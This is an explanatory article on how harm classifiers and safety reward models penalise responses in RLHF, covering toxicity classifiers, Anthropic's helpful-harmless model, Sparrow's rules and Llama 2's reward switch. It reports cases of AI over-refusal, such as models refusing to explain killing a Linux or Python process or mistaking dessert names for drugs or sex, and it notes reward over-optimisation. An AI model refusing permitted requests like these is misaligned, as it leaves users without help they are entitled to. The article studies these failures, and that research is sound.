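# Harm classifiers and separate safety rewards as penalties in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

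## How a harm penalty enters reinforcement learning

A harm penalty lowers the reward that a language model receives in training when its response is harmful. Developers use it in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which the model generates responses, a second model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If responses are scored only for helpfulness, this process can favour dangerous answers, because a complete answer to a dangerous question does what the user asked. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with the question of how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-structured answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Developers can account for both qualities by scoring harm separately.

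Here, the policy is the language model being trained, and a harm scorer is any model that rates how harmful the policy's responses are.

### The training loop

The standard procedure, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, starts from a model that already follows instructions. Each round begins with a prompt from a fixed collection. The policy generates a response by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) after another, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one attempt and full instructions on the next. Once the response is complete, a reward model takes the prompt and response as input and outputs a number for helpfulness. The harm scorer outputs a second number for the same text. The simplest way to combine them is subtraction:

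reward = helpfulness − weight × harm

Developers choose the penalty weight. An update algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with rewards above a baseline more probable and those with rewards below it less probable. The next round samples from the updated policy. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose training method became the template for later work, went through this stage with about 31,000 prompts.

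A response of several hundred tokens usually receives a single score, which does not show which sentence was dangerous. In a video game, by contrast, a learning program can receive a reward at every move.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and long training against it can produce text with high scores and poor quality, a failure that researchers call over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract something else as well, the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a sampled response the deduction is

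β × ln(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction is about 2.3β. A large β holds the policy close to its starting behaviour, and a small β leaves it free to pursue reward.

It is possible to write down the policy that this objective favours. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, give the formula for a harm score that is either 0 or 1, and the same form holds for a graded score:

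new probability ∝ starting probability × exp[(helpfulness − weight × harm) ÷ β]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all possible responses gives the actual probabilities. The severity of a penalty depends on its weight divided by β, so a weight that is mild in one training run may be harsh in another with a smaller β. The formula also multiplies by the starting probability, so a harm penalty can shift probability among responses that the starting model already produces, but it cannot create a careful partial answer that the model never samples.

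### Scores from comparisons and scores from labels

Most helpfulness reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

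P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until this formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 imply that the first response is chosen 88% of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore prove their results about recovering the true reward only up to an additive constant. They argue that this is acceptable because a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That argument concerns a single reward, but when a weighted harm score is subtracted from the helpfulness score, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Doubling every helpfulness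 score shifts the balance between helpfulness and harm exactly as halving the penalty weight would.

Annotators can compare responses for harm too, but comparisons only rank the responses and don't show where harmless ones end and harmful ones begin. Annotators who must choose the more harmful of two responses will pick one whether both are harmless soup recipes or both are working bomb designs. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, arguing that a harmless response can get a high harm score merely because annotators saw it next to an even safer one.

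A classifier instead learns from labels that annotators give each response separately, 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. It computes a raw score f and converts it to a probability of harm, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f). Its loss, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln p for an unsafe response and −ln(1 − p) for a safe one. An output of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the response is unsafe and 2.30 if it is safe. Adding a positive constant to every raw score raises the predicted harm of safe responses and so increases their loss. The labels thus fix the scale, and p = 0.5 (where f = 0) becomes the natural dividing line. Pandit and colleagues built their scorer this way, retraining the last six layers of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and adding a classification layer on top.

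The labelling instructions determine which responses count as unsafe. Dai and colleagues' annotators could label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Pandit and colleagues label as unsafe any response with information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's apparent intent. Under an instruction that broad, even a perfectly accurate classifier could still penalise many ordinary responses about chemistry or locksmithing.

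Subtracting a harm score from the reward does not require a boundary between harmful and harmless responses. Adding the same constant to every harm score lowers every reward equally, so the choice among responses does not change. Designs that act only above a threshold need a boundary, whether they cap the reward, limit average harm or block an answer outright. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a Bradley-Terry score must be calibrated, meaning converted into reliable probabilities, before anyone uses it to decide which responses to let through. Dai and colleagues trained their harm scorer on both comparisons and labels so that it would rank responses and also separate harmful ones from harmless ones.

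### Classifier errors, over-refusal and filters

Precision and recall measure a harm classifier's errors. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 40 safe ones. Its precision is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%, and its recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

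Low recall leaves harmful responses unpenalized, while low precision means that many penalties fall on safe responses. Precision can fall as training makes harmful responses rarer. If only 10 of the next 1,000 responses are harmful and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it flags 8 harmful responses and 44 safe ones, so its precision drops to 15%.

A policy that receives such penalties may learn to over-refuse, declining requests that it could have answered safely. Lambert gives an early example of a chat model that would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from late 2023, similarly refused a request about killing Python processes on a server. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, because operators' instructions to the deployed model and developers' guidelines for training data also affected these refusals.

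Developers also use harm classifiers to filter the prompts and responses of a finished product. Lambert mentions Llama Guard and WildGuard, which can do this in a chat application. When a filter makes a mistake, the user loses one answer, but the language model is unchanged and the operator can adjust the threshold the same day. When a classifier makes a mistake during training, it changes the policy's parameters, and the resulting behaviour can spread to similar prompts and persist after the classifier is removed. Accurate scoring is also harder during training, because each update moves the policy towards text that gets a low harm score, including text that the classifier misjudges.

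### A worked example with a fixed weight

The following numbers are invented. A user asks a risky question, and the policy can give one of three answers: a refusal, a safe partial answer, or a full harmful answer. The harm score is a classifier's probability that the answer is harmful.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm score | Reward at weight 0.3 | Reward at weight 2 | Reward at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
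| Refusal | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.80 | −8.00 |

Write w for the weight. The harmful answer beats the partial answer when

1.0 − 0.90w > 0.6 − 0.10w, so 0.4 > 0.80w, so w < 0.5.

The partial answer beats the refusal when

0.6 − 0.10w > 0 − 0.02w, so 0.6 > 0.08w, so w < 7.5.

The harmful answer therefore scores highest when the weight is below 0.5, the partial answer when it is between 0.5 and 7.5, and the refusal when it is above 7.5. At exactly 0.5, the harmful and partial answers both score 0.55. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) object to simple sums of rewards because a dangerous response can tie with an acceptable one in this way.

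Still, the developers have a wide range of workable weights here, and they have it because the classifier is right about the partial answer. Suppose that it wrongly scores that answer at 0.60. The partial answer now beats the harmful one only when

0.6 − 0.60w > 1.0 − 0.90w, so 0.30w > 0.4, so w > 1.33,

and it beats the refusal only when

0.6 − 0.60w > 0 − 0.02w, so 0.6 > 0.58w, so w < 1.03.

No weight is both above 1.33 and below 1.03, so the partial answer never scores highest. The harmful answer does when 1.0 − 0.90w > −0.02w, or when the weight is below about 1.14. Above that, the refusal does. Developers who respond to harmful output by raising the weight will therefore move the model straight from harmful answers to over-refusal. No finer adjustment of the weight will bring back the safe partial answer, because the cause lies in the classifier.

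*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the general limit behind this result: a weighted sum of objectives cannot reach the parts of their trade-off curve that sag below a straight line between two other points. In the example, a policy that gave the full harmful answer about 66% of the time and refused otherwise would have an average harm score of 0.60 and an average helpfulness of 0.66. That mixture would beat the misjudged partial answer, which has the same harm score but a helpfulness of only 0.6. The partial answer drops below the line between refusal and the full answer once its harm score exceeds about 0.55.

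Errors of this kind occur in practice. Pandit and colleagues tested the harm scorer from *Safe RLHF*, where any score above zero means unsafe. In one case, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the response said that this is not realistic without a lockpick and recommended a locksmith. The response was labeled safe, but the scorer gave it 0.80. The scorer also gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help someone obtain sensitive government data and contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute both scores to sensitivity to keywords. They chose these cases to motivate their own classifier, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often.

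The formula from Nguyen and colleagues uses a yes-or-no label instead of a probability. If the labels are correct, the refusal and the partial answer get no penalty, and the harmful answer's penalty equals the full weight. The partial answer then has the highest reward at every weight above 0.4. In the graded version, the refusal had the highest reward at large weights only because the partial answer had a harm score of 0.10. But if the partial answer is wrongly labelled harmful, it gets the same penalty as the harmful answer and is less helpful, so again it does not have the highest reward at any weight.

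With a KL penalty, the policy gives a mixture of answers, not only the one with the highest reward, as the example has assumed so far. Suppose the weight is 2, β is 0.2 and the starting model gives each of the three answers a third of the time. With the correct harm scores, the formula for the new probabilities gives 90% for the partial answer, 10% for the refusal and 0.2% for the harmful answer. With a mistaken harm score of 0.60 for the partial answer, the refusal rises to 92% and the partial answer falls to 6%. The harmful answer also rises, to 2%, about nine times its former share, because it gains some of the probability that the partial answer lost.

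## Toxicity classifiers and Sparrow's rule model (2020–2022)

Early work on penalising harmful text used classifiers that companies had built to moderate online comments. The usual choice was Perspective API, a Google service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Google defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and trained the classifier on millions of human-labelled comments. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web text, to measure how often language models continue such openings with toxic text. Other researchers then trained models on these prompts, with the Perspective score as the reward.

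### Toxicity scores as the reward

The models in this work only continued a piece of text. They had no user request to fulfill, so the reward had no helpfulness score and consisted almost entirely of the harm score. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) sets the reward to a toxicity classifier's score minus the KL penalty, the only term that preserves the quality of the text.

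In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model, to avoid toxic continuations. Both used 85,000 training prompts and a reversed Perspective score as the reward, with 1 for non-toxic text. The first was PPO with a KL penalty. The second was their own algorithm, Quark, which samples continuations, sorts them into five equal groups by reward, and trains the model to reproduce each continuation when its group's tag precedes the prompt. Quark also uses a KL penalty. To test the Quark model, the researchers put the highest-reward group's tag in front of each prompt. They tested each model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt.

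| Model | Highest toxicity in 25 continuations (average) | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. On story-writing prompts from a different dataset, the chance of a toxic continuation also fell, from 61.0% to 4.8% with PPO and 1.8% with Quark.

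The Perspective classifier provided both the reward and these test scores, so a model could have scored well just by exploiting the classifier's errors. Lu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare texts in pairs. On the RealToxicityPrompts test, the judges rated Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, which is evidence that toxicity really fell. When the judges compared Quark with PPO, they rated each one's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although Quark had the lower Perspective toxicity score.

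The KL penalty matters a great deal when a toxicity score is the only other term, because a model can get a low toxicity score by producing gibberish. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) trained the same GPT-2 model with toxicity labels in the prompt and found the penalty important for preventing this.

Later researchers kept the classifier but changed how they applied it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) gives each sentence a reward equal to the toxicity of the text before the sentence is added minus the toxicity afterward. If the score of a growing text goes from 0.1 to 0.7 with the second sentence and stays there, the second sentence receives −0.6 and the third receives 0. Training with these rewards reached lower toxicity in fewer steps than training with a single score for the whole text, and it produced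 more fluent text. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) still used 1 minus the Perspective score as its reward. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) points out that Perspective's scores can change over time, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

### What human raters found in the flagged text

DeepMind researchers had already questioned how far to trust a lower toxicity score. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways to reduce toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed toxic documents from its training text, rejected toxic outputs with a second classifier, and steered its internal states away from toxic text as it wrote. None of these methods used reinforcement learning, but each relied on a toxicity classifier, as the reward-based methods did.

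According to Perspective's scores, the methods reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% on toxic ones. Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method, chosen to include many with high scores. Average human ratings of toxicity also fell. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest interventions most of these high scores were false positives. Such a drop in precision is expected when harmful text becomes rare.

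Many of the mistakes involved words for identity groups. The researchers trained one model only on documents that Perspective scored below 0.05. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of this model's continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5. The filter discarded 78% of the training documents, and the model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

Filtering damaged the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues measured the damage by prediction loss, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering it did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering harmed predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original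 model had predicted best. Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English, consistent with the findings of *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021).

Dialect affected the measurement of toxicity too. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, the filtered model had a 22% chance of producing a continuation that Perspective rated toxic, compared with 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity with either dialect. Their average scores were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

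If a developer uses such a classifier as a reward, the policy gets less reward for harmless sentences that mention certain groups, and it can raise its reward by avoiding the subject. Perplexity would not reveal the change, because fluent text about other subjects scores just as well. As Welbl and colleagues note, a Perspective score is a probability that text is toxic. It does not measure severity, so a penalty proportional to it can be larger for an obvious mild insult than for a veiled threat.

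### One preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness

A toxicity classifier also misses harm in polite language, such as politely worded instructions for a bank robbery. This gap became more serious as companies turned their models into assistants that answer requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's design, which had no separate harm scorer. One preference model, a reward model trained on human comparisons, scored helpfulness and harmlessness together with a single number.

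Crowdworkers supplied the comparisons through two tasks. For helpfulness, they asked the assistant for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant into using toxic language or helping with a harmful goal, and chose the more harmful response. Attacking a model this way to find its failures is called red-teaming. The initial data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that the workers' choices agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

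The reward in this design has no penalty weight. Developers set the balance earlier, through the mixture of comparisons on which they train the preference model. They can also change how much each kind of comparison counts:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

When Bai and colleagues trained the preference model on only one kind of data, its accuracy on the other kind was much worse than chance, because the fuller answer to a red-teaming prompt is often the more harmful one. Training on both kinds largely fixed this, especially in large models. When they raised λ from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that a model trained on both kinds of data may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly, and that large models do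 this more reliably.

Good accuracy on both kinds of comparison did not guarantee a balanced policy. Earlier in the project, many trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues separated the scores by type of prompt, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

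The researchers give two reasons. Refusing is easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and answer with something like "I can't answer that". The red-teaming data also contained few examples of better responses. Workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so later turns showed the preference model what to avoid but never what a skilled reply would look like. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", the researchers' term for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

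They used more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem. They also recommended that workers choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst. They had tried something similar, but workers found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding its absence. They could change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness to produce models that avoided almost every sensitive subject or models that nearly always engaged. They saw no good reason to use the preference score directly as the reward, and expected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve the worst outputs.

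Within the year, Anthropic changed the design in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. DeepMind still used human judgements of harm, but trained a separate model on them.

### Sparrow's rules and the raters who tried to break them

DeepMind's Sparrow was a chat assistant that answered questions and could cite search results. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They wrote 23 short rules instead of using one broad idea of harm. They drew on research into harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert for the rules on professional advice.

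| Group | Number of rules | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Stereotypes and subtle expressions of bias |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Threats, insults, sexual aggression, attacks on identity, other hateful language |
| Posing as human | 4 | Claims to have a body, a life history or feelings; building a relationship with the user |
| Misinformation | 7 | Implausible claims, conspiracy theories, assumptions about the user, claims to act in the world; medical, legal and financial advice |
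| General harm | 1 | Any other harmful statement |
| Helpfulness | 4 | Making sense, staying on topic, addressing the question, not repeating |

Glaese and colleagues showed each rater one rule and asked the rater to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The rater then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" ratings and reduced the others to a yes or no. They collected 14,576 of these conversations and had raters judge each one against one or more rules.

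The researchers also tested whether specific rules worked better than a general rule against harm. Two raters checked each of 1,078 conversations against every rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful. Specific rules also drew attention to failures that raters would otherwise overlook, such as financial advice. The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at it revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

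### How the rule model works

Sparrow's harm scorer, which Glaese and colleagues call the rule reward model, is a copy of Chinchilla that takes as input a conversation followed by the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow followed it. Training raises the probability of the word "Yes" or "No", whichever matches the human rating, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can score all 23 rules and apply what it learns about insults to threats. It can also process the conversation once and reuse that computation for every rule.

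The researchers compared the rule model with an ordinary classifier that labels a conversation safe or unsafe without seeing a rule. They trained both on the same small set of conversations, then measured the chance that each would rank a randomly chosen conversation with a violation as worse than one without. The rule model reached 0.85 and the ordinary classifier 0.77. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. Needing less data was an advantage because every example of a violation exposed a rater to harmful text.

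A separate preference model learned from comparisons in which raters chose the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each of Sparrow's answers was

reward = preference + (1 ÷ n) × (sum of the n rule scores) − length and formatting penalties

Here a higher rule score means that Sparrow probably followed the rule. Before adding the scores, Glaese and colleagues normalised each one by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation, a measure of how widely the score varies. This removes the arbitrary difference in scale between a comparison score and a probability. They also applied a KL penalty.

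Normalisation does not settle how large the penalty for a violation should be. Because the formula averages over the rules, a serious breach of one rule can have little effect. If a response clearly breaks one rule, so that the normalised score for that rule drops by 5 while the other 22 scores stay the same, the reward falls by 5 ÷ 23, or about 0.22. A preference score only 0.22 standard deviations higher offsets this. The penalty also changes during training. If the policy learns to follow a rule and that rule's scores come to vary half as much, the same raw drop lowers the reward twice as much, even with the reward weights unchanged.

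Glaese and colleagues used a different formula to choose among finished responses. Sparrow generated eight candidates, and the system showed the user the one with the highest value of

(probability that people prefer it to an average response) × (product of the n rule scores)^(1/n)

Multiplying the rule scores penalizes a single violation more than averaging them does, but the penalty is still modest when there are many rules. If one of 23 rules has a score of 0.01 and the rest have scores of 1, the second factor is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. A response that almost certainly breaks a rule, but that people would prefer 61% of the time, therefore scores the same as an average response that fully complies (0.61 × 0.82 is about 0.50).

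### Results and the unsettled weighting

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. This test covered the 18 specific rules on harm and misinformation, but not general harm or the helpfulness rules. Sparrow's replies were also selected from eight candidates, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Glaese and colleagues also compared models without search or reranking, which gives more direct evidence. When they trained only on the preference reward, raters liked the responses much more than those of the original prompted model, but the policy broke rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, and so did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the result to the original model. The training prompts thus mattered as well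 as the penalty, because a policy trained on few hostile conversations rarely breaks a rule during training and so learns little from the rule scores.

Sparrow did no better than the earlier models on the rules against stereotypes, subtle bias, insults, medical advice or legal advice. The researchers suspect that they had too little data for these rules, partly because they limited raters' exposure to upsetting material, and that search results sometimes supported a forbidden answer. They also suggest that the two rewards may have conflicted, because many of the people who chose the best responses had never worked with the rules and may have rewarded answers that broke them.

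Penalising individual responses also failed to prevent bias across many responses. Sparrow was tested on questions about people from different groups, where the text did not contain the answer and the correct response was to say so. Reinforcement learning raised its average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 meant no lean towards stereotypes and 1 meant a complete lean. Scores rose in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the rise seems to have occurred because Sparrow less often declined to answer.

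Glaese and colleagues gave the normalised preference score and the average rule score equal weight in Sparrow's reward, and set no limit on how often the policy could break a rule. They did not claim that this was the right balance. Because raters had judged each rule separately, developers could later change the weight of one rule without collecting new labels, which a single mixed preference score does not allow. The researchers offered no method for choosing the weights, but they proposed that a future system should learn a range of trade-offs in training and let its operators choose between them afterwards.

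## Separate reward models and separate reward heads (2023–2024)

Sparrow's developers added a preference score to a rule score, giving the two equal weight. Meta's Llama 2 is a family of openly released language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta used a rule to select one of the two scores as the reward for each response, rather than adding them.

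### Why Meta trained two reward models

Touvron and colleagues expected a single reward model to struggle with both helpfulness and safety. It would have to learn which of two responses is better and whether the prompt is adversarial, meaning written to provoke a harmful response. Separating the two qualities also let Meta give annotators separate instructions for each.

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches. For the safety comparisons, annotators tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, picked the safer response and noted which responses were safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of these pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only the chosen response was safe.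 Meta excluded pairs in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Both reward models began as copies of the chat model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. A reward model that knows less than the policy could reward false statements that it cannot recognise, and starting from the same model reduces that risk. Training used the usual comparison loss with an added margin m:

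loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The margin is larger when annotators saw a larger difference between the two responses. Suppose the chosen response already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. In a test on the helpfulness model, a margin of this size raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.4%. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can affect PPO because PPO is sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

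The safety model had an auxiliary loss that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With this loss, the share of unsafe test responses that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while average accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The larger gain matters because Meta's design compares the safety score with a fixed threshold.

The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples of its safety comparisons and of public datasets. The safety model trained on a mixture of 90% safety data, from Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that these helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, where annotators often have little besides the quality of the answer to choose on.

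| Test comparisons | Safety model's accuracy | Helpfulness model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, "significantly better" pairs | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The averages are low partly because many pairs were nearly equal in quality. On safety pairs that differed negligibly, the safety model's accuracy was 55.3%.

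Each model did best on its own subject, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the tension between helpfulness and safety. The advantage was 7.0 percentage points for helpfulness but only 1.7 for safety. The helpfulness model had also been trained on some safety comparisons. Both models were specialised, so these figures do not show how much worse a single model trained equally on both kinds of data would have been.

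### A switch in place of a weighted sum

Both reward models output a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better responses. Meta tagged the training prompts that might lead to unsafe responses, and then set the reward as follows:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, in all other cases

The method then replaces the score s with its logit, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It rescales the results to stabilise training and balance them against the KL penalty. PPO came late in the project, and the first four versions of the chat model used only rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward.

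On Meta's safety test, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45% of unsafe responses. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught about 90% of them, but it would also have flagged more safe responses. The misses matter only on untagged prompts, where a harmful response that scores above 0.15 earns its full helpfulness score. On tagged prompts, the reward is always the safety score.

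The precision of 0.89 comes from a test set full of provocative prompts. In Meta's safety comparisons, about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had that share, the same error rates would give a precision below 10% on prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe. Precision on ordinary prompts may be higher than this, because safe answers to ordinary questions are probably easier to recognise.

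Touvron and colleagues give two real responses whose safety and helpfulness scores differ widely. One explains how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme, and scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The other refuses to help a car dealer cheat customers, and scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. The Ponzi explanation would earn 0.21 on a tagged prompt. On an untagged one it would pass the threshold and earn 0.98, so the reward for the same text depends almost entirely on the tag.

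We can also apply the switch to the refusal, partial answer and harmful answer from the earlier fixed-weight example. Here the safety score is 1 minus the classifier's probability of harm.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Reward on an untagged prompt | Reward on a tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
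| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The partial answer scores higher on an untagged prompt, and the refusal scores higher on a tagged one because the helpfulness score no longer counts. The logit widens the refusal's lead, turning the gap between 0.98 and 0.90 into 1.7 points, about the same as the gap between 0.50 and 0.15. Meta's safety model could in principle score a useful safe answer above a bare refusal, since some of its training data concerned helpfulness. But its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was only 56.2%, so this signal was weak.

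On untagged prompts, the switch still gives the partial answer the highest reward after a classifier error that made every fixed weight fail. If the classifier wrongly gives the partial answer a harm probability of 0.60, its safety score falls to 0.40. That is above 0.15, so the answer keeps its reward of 0.6. Underestimating harm is more serious. If the classifier gives the harmful answer a harm probability of 0.80 instead of 0.90, its safety score is 0.20 and its reward rises from 0.10 to 1.0, above the partial answer's 0.6.

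The table also shows that, on the untagged prompt, the harmful answer gets a higher reward than the refusal (0.10 against 0), because the formula uses a safety score for one and a helpfulness score for the other. The two scores have the same range but measure different things. If a policy produced only refusals and harmful answers for such a prompt, training would favour the harmful ones.

### More safety data and more false refusals

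Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage and one without. Adding these prompts raised safety scores on the safety test and left helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test about the same. Both sets of scores came from Meta's own reward models.

In another experiment, the researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They then ran supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on the pretrained Llama 2 model with each mixture. The results therefore concern the data mixture and not the switch. As the share of safety data grew, average safety rose and very low safety scores gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed constant.

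Refusals changed in a way that the average did not show. The researchers trained a classifier to find refusals that cited irrelevant safety concerns and applied it to two sets of prompts.

| Prompts | False refusals, lowest rate | False refusals, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 case) | 0.05% (8 cases) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

The borderline prompts looked dangerous but were harmless. The model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it took this for a drug, and it refused to help with a "bomb drink" for a party. False refusals rose with the amount of safety data on both borderline and ordinary prompts, but they were so rare on ordinary prompts that they barely affected average helpfulness. More than half of the borderline refusals already occurred with the smallest amount of safety data, so safety data cannot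 account for all of them.

The safety model gave higher scores to some of these mistakes. One prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. A model trained without safety data described a spicy Thai dish, which was wrong but harmless, and its answer scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data warned the user against sexual activity with a pan, and its answer scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If Meta had tagged this prompt as risky, the switch would have rewarded the warning far more than the answer about food.

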